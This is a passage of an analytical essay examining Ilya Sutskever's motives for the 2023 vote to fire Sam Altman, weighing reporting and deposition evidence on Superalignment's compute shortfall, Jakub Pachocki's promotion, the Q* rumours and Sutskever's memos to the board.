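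In a New Yorker investigation that Zvi quoted at length in *OpenAI #16* in 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team got less compute than it had been promised. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

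The evidence that OpenAI did not keep its promise is strong, although most of these sources are anonymous and the two articles may rely on some of the same people. Leike complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. In the passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better chips for profitable work, but does not deny that the team got far less than 20%.

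It is much less clear how short of compute the team was before the firing. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, while another said the problem had been there from the start. Both could be true. If the team was already short of compute that autumn, Sutskever had seen OpenAI fall behind on a public promise about safety before he voted against Altman. But only about four months passed between the announcement and the vote, enough time for one or two quarterly budgets, and neither article gives a figure for that period. The broken pledge may have been a motive for him, but the evidence is weak.

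After the firing, Leike ran the team without Sutskever. Some reports said Sutskever was still helping to lead it remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike resigned immediately after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024. On 17 May, Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time", according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

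OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. John Schulman, another co-founder, was to take over the alignment work. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised to do more on safety, but they put more weight on rigorously testing the models OpenAI was building than on theoretical ways to control future ones, which was nearly the opposite of Sutskever and Leike's priorities.

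Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the 2026 trial that she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both Superalignment and its AGI Readiness team, according to The Mendocino Voice. She also told the court that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work. The reports written in May 2024 are a safer guide than her testimony to when Superalignment ended.

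### Sutskever's position as head of the team

Superalignment arguably added to Sutskever's authority. He and Leike called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet". Most of the old alignment team joined it, as did researchers from other parts of the company, and OpenAI had publicly promised it a large block of compute. Sutskever also remained chief scientist and a director. Kahn's sources thought his rank mattered a great deal to the team, since nobody else on it had enough "political capital" to argue successfully for chips.

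But Sutskever had earned that political capital through his earlier work, including on the GPT models, not from leading Superalignment. It also may not have been enough. If the refusals began before November 2023, even the chief scientist could not get his own team the compute that OpenAI had publicly promised.

The stronger evidence is that the job took him away from the company's main work. OpenAI announced that he had made superintelligence alignment his "core research focus", and MIT Technology Review reported that he was no longer concentrating on the next flagship model. Hao's figure of half his time suggests that he stepped back only partly, and as chief scientist he presumably still had duties across Research. Even so, OpenAI's revenue and its standing with Microsoft depended on the next GPT model, so a senior researcher who stepped back from it was likely to lose influence.

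The weak-to-strong paper marks all of its twelve authors as primary except Leike and Sutskever. That is normal for people who direct a project, and it is a small clue that Sutskever guided the new team's experiments more than he ran them. The paper also thanks Jakub Pachocki for technical advice, so Superalignment had some contact with the people working on OpenAI's main models.

Sutskever seems to have made the move willingly. In the October interview he said the problem was obviously important and did not hint that anyone had pushed him into working on it, though he probably would not have told a reporter if someone had. Altman helped create the team. According to the New Yorker, he had talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began arguing for an in-house team instead. Leike, after quitting in protest, called the team "a pretty effective retention tool", but he was talking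 about keeping researchers at OpenAI. None of this is evidence that Altman wanted to move Sutskever out of the way.

So Sutskever probably gave up some of his influence over the main models by choice. That weakens the idea that he turned on Altman because he had been pushed aside, but doesn't rule it out. He could have wanted to spend half his time on safety and still expected to have the final say over the rest of OpenAI's research, where Pachocki was becoming more important during the same months.

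## Jakub Pachocki's promotion and Sutskever's smaller research role

In autumn 2023, Altman promoted Jakub Pachocki, who had worked under Sutskever, to director of research. The board fired Altman a few weeks later. Early news reports suggested that Sutskever had resented the change, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues it was one of two reasons for the firing. In the Altman memo, however, Sutskever presented the promotion as an example of Altman's dishonesty.

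### Pachocki's work at OpenAI

Pachocki has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University and has led research at OpenAI since 2017, according to a company biography (OpenAI, 2024). He led two of OpenAI's best-known projects, OpenAI Five and GPT-4. OpenAI Five was a program that learned to play the team video game Dota 2, mostly by playing against itself, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. GPT-4 is the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI also credits him with helping to refocus the company on scaling up its neural networks. Sutskever had argued for the same approach for years, so the two men did not obviously disagree about how to build better AI.

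OpenAI described Pachocki generously in the biography because it was introducing him as Sutskever's successor. The New York Times, in a November 2023 report carried by Deccan Herald, said only that he "helped oversee" GPT-4. The biography also implies that he ran both projects as director of research, but OpenAI had finished both before he got that title.

Pachocki still had a strong claim to the job. He had just led work on OpenAI's most capable model, while Sutskever had moved much of his effort to safety. Somebody had to direct work on the next model, and Altman could easily have chosen Pachocki without meaning to hurt Sutskever.

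### What changed in October

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), published on the day of the firing, reported that OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities a month earlier, around the middle of October. The New York Times wrote that weekend that Pachocki's promotion had come "in recent weeks". In December, a longer Times investigation, carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, dated the promotion to October. Pachocki certainly had the title by 17 November, because Victor and Efrati, in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*, called him director of research when they reported that he had quit that night.

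The accounts differ more on where this left him in relation to Sutskever.

| Account | Written | Pachocki's new position | Sutskever's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 17 November 2023 | Not mentioned, only that Sutskever had fewer responsibilities | Appealed to the board and won over some directors, including Toner |
| The New York Times, in Deccan Herald | Weekend of 18 November 2023 | Alongside Sutskever, after a position below him | Objected to what he saw as a diminished role |
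| Kevin Scott's email | 19 November 2023 | In the lead, after working for Sutskever | Had a "very, very hard time" with it |
| The New York Times, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser | December 2023 | On the same level as Sutskever | Saw it as a slight and told several directors he might quit |

Nobody reported that Sutskever now had to answer to Pachocki. Sutskever was still chief scientist and a director, so "alongside" is probably right about formal rank. But Scott may also have been right that Pachocki had taken the lead, since two people can hold equal rank while one directs the company's main models and the other runs a safety team. Pachocki's title doesn't settle who was in charge either, because OpenAI also had a vice president of research, Bob McGrew. Most likely, Pachocki was formally Sutskever's equal but had more control over the next flagship model. Sutskever had been the senior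 of the two, so even equal rank was a loss for him.

Bloomberg's report and the two Times reports probably describe the same reorganisation, since the dates match and a new research director would naturally take over some of the chief scientist's work. But none of them says this explicitly, and OpenAI may have made two separate decisions.

Bloomberg also described the cut as "reflecting friction between him and Altman and Brockman". If that is correct, the friction began before Sutskever lost any responsibilities and was partly why he lost them. His smaller role would then be less likely to have started the friction, though it could have made it worse.

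Two people told the Times that Sutskever had said to several directors that he might quit, and that the board took this as an ultimatum to choose between him and Altman. His lawyer said it was "categorically false" that he had threatened to quit. These accounts could both be accurate, since Sutskever may have mentioned leaving without meaning it as a threat. If the directors did hear an ultimatum, they had a practical reason to take his complaints seriously, because they risked losing their most famous scientist.

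### Scott's email and the dispute over GPUs

Scott sent his email at 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, two days after the firing. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduces its opening. He addressed it to Frank X. Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, and the other recipients included Nadella, company president Brad Smith and chief financial officer Amy Hood. Scott offered to help Shaw with the timeline and with "our best understanding of what was going on". He wrote that Sutskever and Altman had been "increasingly at odds" about a number of things, and he named two.

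One issue was the competition for GPUs between Research and Applied, in which every success for Applied left Research with a smaller share of OpenAI's supply. The other was Pachocki's promotion. Scott wrote that Sutskever had had a "very, very hard time" with someone who used to work for him becoming the leader.

Scott was in a good position to know about the chips, because OpenAI's technology ran on Microsoft's computers. His account also fits the shortage of computing capacity that followed ChatGPT's release. The shortage affected Sutskever as chief scientist, because he had an interest in how much compute Research got overall. It also affected him as head of Superalignment, because he had to compete with other researchers for a share of that compute, and whoever directed the main model work would be a strong competitor.

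This makes it hard to say what motive the dispute gave him. Sutskever could have objected to Applied's share because he thought OpenAI was rushing out products, because he wanted faster research, or because his own team was short of chips. Hao's sources described him as worried about both research and safety under Altman, so he may not have separated these complaints.

Altman was trying to get more chips. According to Bloomberg, he wanted to raise tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a new company that would compete with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He met investors in the region in September. Three people told the Times that the board worried he was not sharing all his plans. Bloomberg's source said that Sutskever and his allies on the board disliked Altman using OpenAI's name to raise money and feared that his new businesses might not have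 the same governance as OpenAI.

A new chip company would have taken years to produce anything, so it could not have settled that autumn's arguments over compute. Even so, Sutskever might have welcomed the plan if he had only wanted more GPUs for his researchers. Bloomberg reported that he was concerned about who would control the new company, which resembles his fear in 2017 that Musk would end up with sole control of AGI.

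Scott's explanation of the firing itself deserves more caution. The directors had told Microsoft almost nothing. When Nadella phoned Murati that Friday to ask for the board's reasons, she had no answers, according to the Times. He then asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said no and spoke in generalities. Scott therefore had to infer Sutskever's motives from what he knew of OpenAI and what other people there told him, most of whom wanted Altman back.

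Scott's version of events also suited Microsoft, because it made the firing look like the result of an ordinary office rivalry. He was writing to Microsoft's communications chief in the middle of a public fight. Neither of the two causes he gave concerned Altman's honesty, although a lack of candour was the only reason the board had given in public.

There are also good reasons to take the email seriously. Scott was writing privately to senior colleagues who were about to make very expensive decisions, so he had little to gain by misleading them. He hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "our best understanding". He didn't know that Sutskever would change sides the next day. Two people had also told the Times separately that Sutskever resented his diminished role, although they may have been the people talking to Microsoft.

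The email is good evidence that well-informed people believed within two days of the firing that Pachocki's rise had hurt Sutskever, and he probably was hurt. It is much weaker evidence that this was why he voted to fire Altman. Scott could have seen or heard about Sutskever's unhappiness, but he had no access to the board's discussions and could only guess how much it had influenced them.

### The "Jakub story" in the Altman memo

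Sutskever gave his own version in a section of the Altman memo, weeks before Scott wrote anything. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called the episode "the Jakub story" and read out the section's opening, where Sutskever wrote that it involved Altman "lying, undermining Mira [Murati], undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". The opening also mentions joint work with Brockman and Pachocki, which suggests that Brockman, who did hands-on work on OpenAI's main models, was part of the dispute.

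According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Eddy asked what the lying had been, and Sutskever answered that Altman had told the two researchers "conflicting things" about how OpenAI would be run. Eddy then asked whether he had perceived that as lying. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questions were close to harassment and said she would shut them down. After some argument, Eddy moved on to another part of the memo without getting an answer.

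Her question was fair. Someone who tells two people different things may be lying, but may also have changed their mind or be trying to keep both happy. The two main books on the period give different accounts of what Altman did.

Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had promised both Sutskever and Pachocki that they could direct OpenAI's research. According to Zvi's summary of her article in *OpenAI #12*, the company lost months of productivity as a result. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, Altman privately took Pachocki's side in a dispute between the two men without telling Sutskever. SuperSummary's study guide to the book says that their teams ended up on parallel or overlapping projects without clear direction.

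In Hagey's version, Altman made two promises and was in a position to know that he couldn't keep both, which comes close to lying. In Hao's version, he had already decided but let Sutskever believe the question was still open. That is concealment, but Altman need not have said anything false. The two versions may also describe successive stages, in which Altman first encouraged both men and later settled on Pachocki without saying so. Either way, both men would have thought they were in charge of the same work, which is what Sutskever meant by "conflicting things".

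Murati described the same habit at the trial. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she was concerned about Altman saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her testimony supports Sutskever's but is not fully independent of it, because she gave him most of the material for his memo and he named her as another person Altman had undermined in this episode. She may also have been a source for one or both of the books.

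Altman's conduct can be interpreted more kindly. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2023 that he described his way of running OpenAI as "dynamic", which included giving people leadership roles for a time and later hiring others to do the job. A chief executive might reasonably let two strong researchers pursue competing ideas and then back the better one, but only if both know they are competing. Sutskever complained that he and Pachocki had been told different things.

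The Journal also reported that Sutskever described the promotion to his fellow directors that autumn as part of a long pattern in which Altman set employees against each other or promised the same responsibilities to two executives. He made this argument before the vote, so he did not invent it for the lawsuit to cover up hurt feelings. But he needed an argument that would persuade the directors, and accusing Altman of lying to him was far more persuasive than objecting to a colleague's promotion.

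Sutskever took many of the memo's claims from Murati and never checked them. Unlike most of the memo, this episode includes statements that Altman made to him directly. He would still have needed Pachocki or someone else to tell him what Altman had said to Pachocki, and the questions in the released pages do not cover how he found out.

### Whether the promotion turned him against Altman

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the firing. Pachocki was promoted about a month before it, so the promotion could have been the original cause only if Sutskever's estimate was wrong by around eleven months, which would be a large error even after two years.

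The rivalry began before the promotion, though. If OpenAI lost months of work to the confusion, the rivalry must have begun by the summer of 2023, perhaps earlier. In Zvi's summary of Hagey's article, this was when Sutskever "started looking to replace Altman". That need not contradict his testimony, in which he distinguished between considering Altman's removal and planning it. He may have doubted Altman from late 2022 but started looking for a way to act on those doubts only after the trouble over Pachocki.

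The timing makes the promotion a plausible trigger. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever lost responsibilities in mid-October and "later appealed to the board", which fired Altman within about a month. Sutskever had not acted in the spring, although the board had by then shrunk enough to make removing Altman possible. Something seems to have changed by the autumn, and a setback to his own position would explain it.

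Other reports make the order of events less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sutskever approached other directors in early October to recommend firing Altman, possibly before the promotion was official. The Times wrote that he and the three independent directors had been talking behind Altman's back "for months". If so, the talks began in the summer or early autumn, and a promotion in October could not have started them, only made Sutskever more determined. Yet in October he was still discussing with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, which does not suggest that he and Toner had been close allies since the summer.

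In the same autumn as the promotion, Altman was seeking money for his chip company and arguing with directors over who should fill three empty board seats. Murati had confronted him about several problems, including the dispute between Sutskever and Pachocki, and Hao writes that he became defensive and froze her out. In September she took her concerns to Toner. This may have mattered as much to Sutskever as his own setback, since he had long been talking to Murati about removing Altman and could not have documented his case without her. Having a senior executive who was willing to speak to a director made the effort more likely to succeed.

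For the independent directors, the promotion was one example among several. Toner testified, as Fortune reported, that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever reaching out to share his concerns, but she named no single cause. Sutskever's memo also treats the promotion as one example among several. Judging by the page numbers in the deposition, the section on Pachocki begins about twenty pages in, after sections on Altman's departure from his previous job and on a safety review. It may be one of the longer sections, since the next one the lawyers discussed starts sixteen pages later. The three independent directors also had nothing to gain from Sutskever running research instead of Pachocki. They might have fired a successful chief executive if they thought he habitually misled his staff, but they would hardly have done so to soothe a colleague's pride.

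Sutskever's doubts probably began before the promotion, but the promotion may well have pushed him to act on them, and he then used it as one piece of evidence among many. It is unclear whether the loss of authority or the way Altman handled it bothered him more. He learned of both at about the same time and from the same events, and he may not have been able to separate them himself. The events also had a personal side. Sutskever had once counted Altman and Brockman as friends and had officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019, according to the New Yorker article copied on Readwise.

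A few facts count against the idea that Sutskever acted out of simple envy of Pachocki. He had given up much of his work on the main models by choice. He asked the directors to dismiss Altman and wrote a second critical memo about Brockman, but there is no account of him trying to have Pachocki demoted or removed. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he praised Pachocki, his successor, along with Altman, Brockman and Murati, as Fortune reported. That praise is weaker evidence, because people tend to be polite in farewell messages and Sutskever still owned a great many OpenAI shares. Together, though, these facts suggest that his anger was directed at Altman and Brockman, who ran the company.

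### Q* and "What did Ilya see?"

While the directors stayed silent about their reasons for firing Altman, a more exciting explanation spread. On 23 November 2023, two days after OpenAI and Altman agreed on his return, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a new AI that could threaten humanity. According to Fortune (2023), after Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged in an internal email that it had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some employees thought might be a breakthrough toward AGI.

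Q* could reportedly do very well on basic mathematics tests. This seemed important because language models such as ChatGPT work by predicting likely next words. That method can produce a convincing essay, but a mathematics problem usually has one right answer and can take several steps, all of which have to be correct. A model that reliably solved such problems might be able to reason, which is useful for much more than mathematics.

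People quickly linked Q* to Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, had talked publicly about superintelligence going rogue, and had just helped fire Altman without explaining why. Musk wondered in public what had scared him. On 24 November the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?", and the question became a running joke among people who follow AI. The premise was that something Sutskever saw in the laboratory had frightened him into acting.

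The later evidence gives this theory almost no support. In his summary on the first page of the Altman memo, Sutskever accuses Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He does not mention Q* or any frightening discovery in the released testimony. Toner also spoke of Altman's behaviour. Sutskever's doubts went back at least a year, so a breakthrough in the autumn of 2023 could not have started them. The Verge's *Chaos and lies*, an article on the new testimony, opens by recalling the "What did Ilya see?" meme, and its headline gives a much more ordinary answer than a breakthrough.

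Evidence from the time supports the same conclusion. The Times reported that, on the morning after the firing, OpenAI employees received a message saying the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practice". The message is not conclusive, because OpenAI's managers knew little more about the board's reasons than their staff did. Sutskever's own behaviour is stronger evidence. Within three days he was asking for Altman's return, which would have been very strange if he believed that Altman was about to release something that could destroy humanity.

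None of this disproves the Reuters report. Q* existed, and some researchers may well have written to the board about it. Only a small part of Sutskever's deposition is public, so he may have discussed the project in the rest. But AI models that anyone can use now routinely solve basic mathematics problems, so in hindsight Q* looks like an early step in ordinary progress.

A more modest version of the theory fits the evidence better. Sutskever thought that AGI was close, and the closer it seemed, the more it mattered whether the person in charge of it was honest. The New Yorker article reports that some of Altman's colleagues did not trust him to, as one put it, "have his finger on the button". If Sutskever felt the same way, his expectations about AI would have made his concerns about Altman's conduct more urgent, even without a particular discovery.

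After the firing, people also searched for clues in what Sutskever had posted on Twitter that autumn. He had written about ego in September, and in early October he wrote that people who value intelligence "above all other human qualities" were going to have a bad time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup could signal a shift in focus from market dominance* quoted the October post and suggested that he had acted over AI safety. But he named nobody in the post, and it could as easily have been about Altman, Pachocki's promotion, what will happen to clever people once machines are cleverer, or nothing at OpenAI. The posts are very weak evidence for any theory about the firing, because readers could find support in them for whichever theory they already held.

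## The memos to the independent directors, autumn 2023

Before the board fired Altman, Sutskever set out the case against him in a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. The memo is better evidence of his reasons than anything he posted on Twitter, because he wrote it in confidence for the people whose votes he needed. But he took most of it from one colleague, Mira Murati, and checked very little of it. He also sent the directors a memo about Greg Brockman, but much less is publicly known about that one.

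### From a hint to a written case

Sutskever and Murati had been talking about removing Altman for a long time, and Murati had her own grievances. According to Zvi's summary of Keach Hagey's article in The Wall Street Journal, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. She blamed Altman for allowing it.

In late September 2023 Sutskever emailed Toner to ask whether she could talk the next day. According to Hagey's description of the call, which the blogger lennxa quotes in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*, the two hardly ever spoke outside board meetings, and Sutskever hesitated for some time before he gave her a clue: "You should talk to Mira more."

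In this version, when Sutskever first approached Toner, he sent her to Murati and did not accuse Altman of anything. Karen Hao also places Murati's complaints to Toner in September, and the word "more" suggests that Toner and Murati were already in touch. But Toner told the court that Sutskever's approach was a starting point for the firing. Perhaps Murati's complaints sounded like ordinary executive frustration until a co-founder and fellow director took them seriously.

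Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he told them that Altman lied and set executives against one another, and they were concerned. One of them asked for evidence only after these conversations. Sutskever thought it was most likely D'Angelo, though all three might have asked together, and he could not say when. He remembered being asked simply whether he had screenshots.

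Sutskever answered with a 52-page document. Asked whether he had wanted the directors to act on it, he said he had wanted them to know about it, but that he thought action was appropriate, by which he meant "termination".

The directors reasonably wanted something in writing before they fired a successful chief executive, but they asked a man who had already made up his mind to assemble it. Sutskever said he was "pretty careful" in writing the memo, and he may have been, but he was arguing for a conclusion. If the directors wanted to know what Altman or his defenders would say, they had to find out for themselves.

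Nobody has given a firm date for the memo. Sutskever wrote in it about Jakub Pachocki's promotion, which most reports place in October, so he probably finished it between then and the vote on 17 November. His call to Toner came about seven weeks before the vote, so if the talks began with that call, the Times slightly exaggerated in reporting "months" of them.

### Toner's October paper

While these talks were going on, Sutskever told Altman that he supported removing Toner from the board. In October she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Two years later, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, that he remembered the praise but not what the criticism was. He said he had found the article strange for Toner to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He also said he had discussed her departure with at least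 Altman, and had favoured it "at least at one point".

So within weeks of steering Toner towards Murati, he was prepared to lose her from a board on which every vote mattered.

Removing a director took four of six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three, so they needed one more. According to Zvi's summary, Hagey reported that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave because of the article. McCauley had not said this, and Hagey called it a particularly egregious lie. If her report is right, Altman was in effect telling Sutskever that a majority supported removing Toner.

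Anyone who wanted to fire Altman that autumn had good reason to keep Toner on the board. If she had been removed, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had the three votes needed to fire him on a board of five. But if Altman had then filled her seat with an ally, they would have needed four votes and been one short.

Sutskever may have gone along with Altman to avoid making him suspicious. He was afraid Altman would find out about his talks with the independent directors, and defending Toner warmly might have been risky. But he didn't give this explanation under oath. He said he had disapproved of the article, and he still seemed to in 2025.

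Sutskever more likely meant it. He could believe both that Altman was dishonest and that Toner had behaved badly, and in early October he may not have thought of her as an ally. If Altman had also told him that McCauley agreed, removing Toner would have looked like the board's consensus and not only Altman's project.

The most likely order is that Sutskever hinted to Toner in late September, she published the article in October, and he then told Altman she should go. He sent her the memo after that, or possibly at about the same time. His phrase "at least at one point" suggests he changed his mind, and learning that Altman had misquoted McCauley would have been a good reason to.

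That episode would have given him an example of Altman's dishonesty that did not depend on Murati, because Altman had made the statement directly to Sutskever and McCauley could say whether it was true. But when Eddy questioned him, Sutskever could not remember the specifics of his conversation with Altman about Toner. The story therefore depends on Hagey's sources, and Sutskever's answers are consistent with it but do not confirm it.

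### Why he kept the memos secret

Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not sent it to the whole board, Sutskever answered that he was having these discussions only with the independent directors. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

He also used a form of disappearing email, which recipients cannot open after a certain time. He worried that the memos would leak, though when Molo asked what harm a leak would do, he called it "a generalized concern". Before he sent the Altman memo, he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI except, probably, Murati.

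The other directors seem to have shared his fear. According to The Decoder, all four agreed that they had to act quickly and take Altman by surprise, because he would do everything he could to stop them if he learned of the plan. Hagey describes Murati as in "terror" of Altman finding out.

They had some grounds for it. The plan needed all four votes, so Altman had to win over only one director to defeat it, and he was already trying to remove one of them from the board. Sutskever had also seen what happened when Murati criticised Altman to his face, and he described it in the memo as retaliation.

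But because the memos were secret, Altman and Brockman could not answer the charges, and neither could the colleagues whose words and actions Sutskever described. If he had got something wrong, hardly anyone who could correct him would ever see the memos.

Sutskever sent the memos by disappearing email, but copies of both survived. The Altman memo became Exhibit 19 in *Musk v. Altman*, and Sutskever's lawyers had a copy of the one about Brockman.

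### What the Altman memo contained

The two sets of lawyers took Sutskever through parts of the memo, referring to the page numbers stamped on the exhibit. Eddy described page 529 as the second page, which shows roughly where each passage falls in the 52-page memo.

| Page of the memo | Heading or subject | Sutskever's allegation | His source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summary | Altman lies, undermines his executives and sets them against one another | His own conclusion |
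| 2 | Y Combinator | Altman's previous employer pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap had told her |
| 2 | Stripe | Brockman's previous employer "essentially fired" him | Murati |
| 4 | "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Altman misreported what a company lawyer had said about a safety review | Murati, including all the screenshots |
| 13 onwards | "Pitting People Against Each Other" | Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati, and took no firm position on Dario Amodei's demands | Murati for the claim about Daniela |
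| 21 onwards | Pachocki | Altman told Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things | Partly his own experience |
| 37 onwards | "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Altman punished Murati for criticising him | Murati, including her written review of Altman |
| 43 | Text messages between Altman and Brockman | Not public | Murati, as far as he could remember |

Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies, before he worked full-time at OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that Altman had created chaos there, started lots of new projects and set people against each other. The claim mattered because it made Altman's behaviour at OpenAI look like a lasting trait. A director might hope that a chief executive would outgrow problems caused by OpenAI's sudden success, but would be less hopeful if he had lost his previous job for the same behaviour.

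It was also one of the weakest claims. Sutskever got it from Murati, who got it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Eddy didn't ask how Lightcap knew. The claim about Brockman and Stripe, a payments company, came from Murati alone. When Eddy asked why he hadn't checked it with Brockman, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

The section on retaliation was about Murati's own treatment. She had given Altman critical feedback, and Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, then attended their meetings. Zvi's summary of Hagey's article adds that Altman kept bringing Yoon to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board.

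If that is accurate, it was serious, because Altman was using his authority over an executive to keep information from the directors who supervised him. But a manager can also have a respectable reason for bringing in HR when a working relationship breaks down, such as having a neutral witness. Sutskever's heading called the retaliation "subtle". Yoon had been in the room and might have been able to tell whether this was retaliation, but Sutskever did not speak to her.

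### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

The memo's passage about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) has the clearest link to safety. It concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of OpenAI's main model at the time. Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the board before release. Murati asked Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, who told her something different.

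Sutskever told Eddy that he had not discussed the episode with Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. When she asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had thought he knew at the time but realised "in hindsight" that he had not known.

Murati gave her own account in a recorded deposition, which lawyers played to the jury in May 2026. A lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She said that Kwon's version and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to a summary on AI Directory.

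Murati's testimony makes this allegation much stronger. The memo gave it second-hand, but she had heard Altman's statement herself and repeated her account under penalty of perjury. She was also the memo's source for it, however, and the court reports give Kwon's side only through her.

Altman and Kwon could have ended up with different versions without either of them lying. For example, a lawyer might say that no law requires a review, and a chief executive in a hurry might take this to mean that the company could skip it. Murati did not believe Altman had made an honest mistake, but she could only infer what he was thinking.

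Zvi thinks skipping the review would not have been crazy, but that lying about the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. Sutskever has the same emphasis in his heading, where he complains that Altman lied to Murati about Kwon. If AI Directory's summary is right, OpenAI did not release the model without a review, so the main damage was to Murati's trust in what Altman told her.

The independent directors had other reasons to find the story plausible. According to Zvi's summary, Altman had claimed that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner checked and found that it had approved only one. At least that example did not depend on Murati or Sutskever. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman had not told the directors.

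### The Brockman memo and the two page counts

Sutskever testified that he also wrote a "similar" memo critical of Brockman and sent it to the board. Its contents did not come up in his public testimony. At the end of the deposition, Molo complained that he had learned of the memo only that day. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that press reports and one of Molo's exhibits had mentioned it, and that Molo's side had never asked for it. The court later ordered Sutskever to hand over the memo.

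The Altman memo contains some clues to what the Brockman memo may have covered. In it, Sutskever included the claim about Stripe, mentioned Brockman in the section on Pachocki and reproduced text messages between Brockman and Altman. Murati's complaint that Brockman went around her to Altman would also have been an obvious subject. None of this establishes what Sutskever accused Brockman of, or how good the evidence was.

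The Brockman memo explains a discrepancy in the press coverage. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, a report on the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, says that Sutskever compiled roughly 70 pages of memos. The deposition gives 52, but that is the length of the Altman memo alone, and the higher figure covers memos about both men. The Brockman memo was therefore probably about 18 pages long.

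Farrow and Marantz also had a separate set of documents connected with Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of Amodei's and Sutskever's papers together as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", so the phrase doesn't describe the Altman memo alone.

### One witness behind most of the evidence

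Sutskever said he had used the screenshots to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". This can be a sound way to show a pattern, because any one incident might be a misunderstanding, but a dozen similar incidents involving different people would be hard to dismiss that way.

The argument works best when the incidents come from separate sources. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did several claims without screenshots. If she had misread or resented Altman, that would have affected many of the examples. The number of incidents therefore makes the evidence look broader than it was.

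Sutskever did not check Murati's claims with Lightcap, Kwon, Yoon or Brockman. He said that it had not occurred to him, and that he "fully believed" what she told him. He did not cite the risk of exposing the plan, which would have been a fairly good reason not to ask them.

Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to people including Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, and Nick Ryder, an OpenAI researcher. He also named Peter Welinder, a colleague, as a witness. But he never discussed these suggestions with the other directors, and he did not know whether anyone had acted on them. To his knowledge, nobody on the board spoke to Welinder.

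By 2025 Sutskever thought differently about this kind of evidence. He told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". This was a concession about a document he had used to argue for firing someone, but when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

His "no" may have meant only that he had learned nothing new about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which Eddy had just been asking about. He had not retracted the main charge, and at the trial seven months later, according to Reuters, he confirmed that Altman's conduct had included undermining executives and pitting them against one another.

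Murati's testimony supports the core of the memo. According to The Standard, she said that Altman had sometimes been deceptive with her and others, had set executives against one another and had undermined her as technology chief. She accused him of "creating chaos", as Sutskever had written about Altman's time at Y Combinator. She can confirm only what happened at OpenAI, so her testimony doesn't strengthen the claims about Y Combinator and Stripe.

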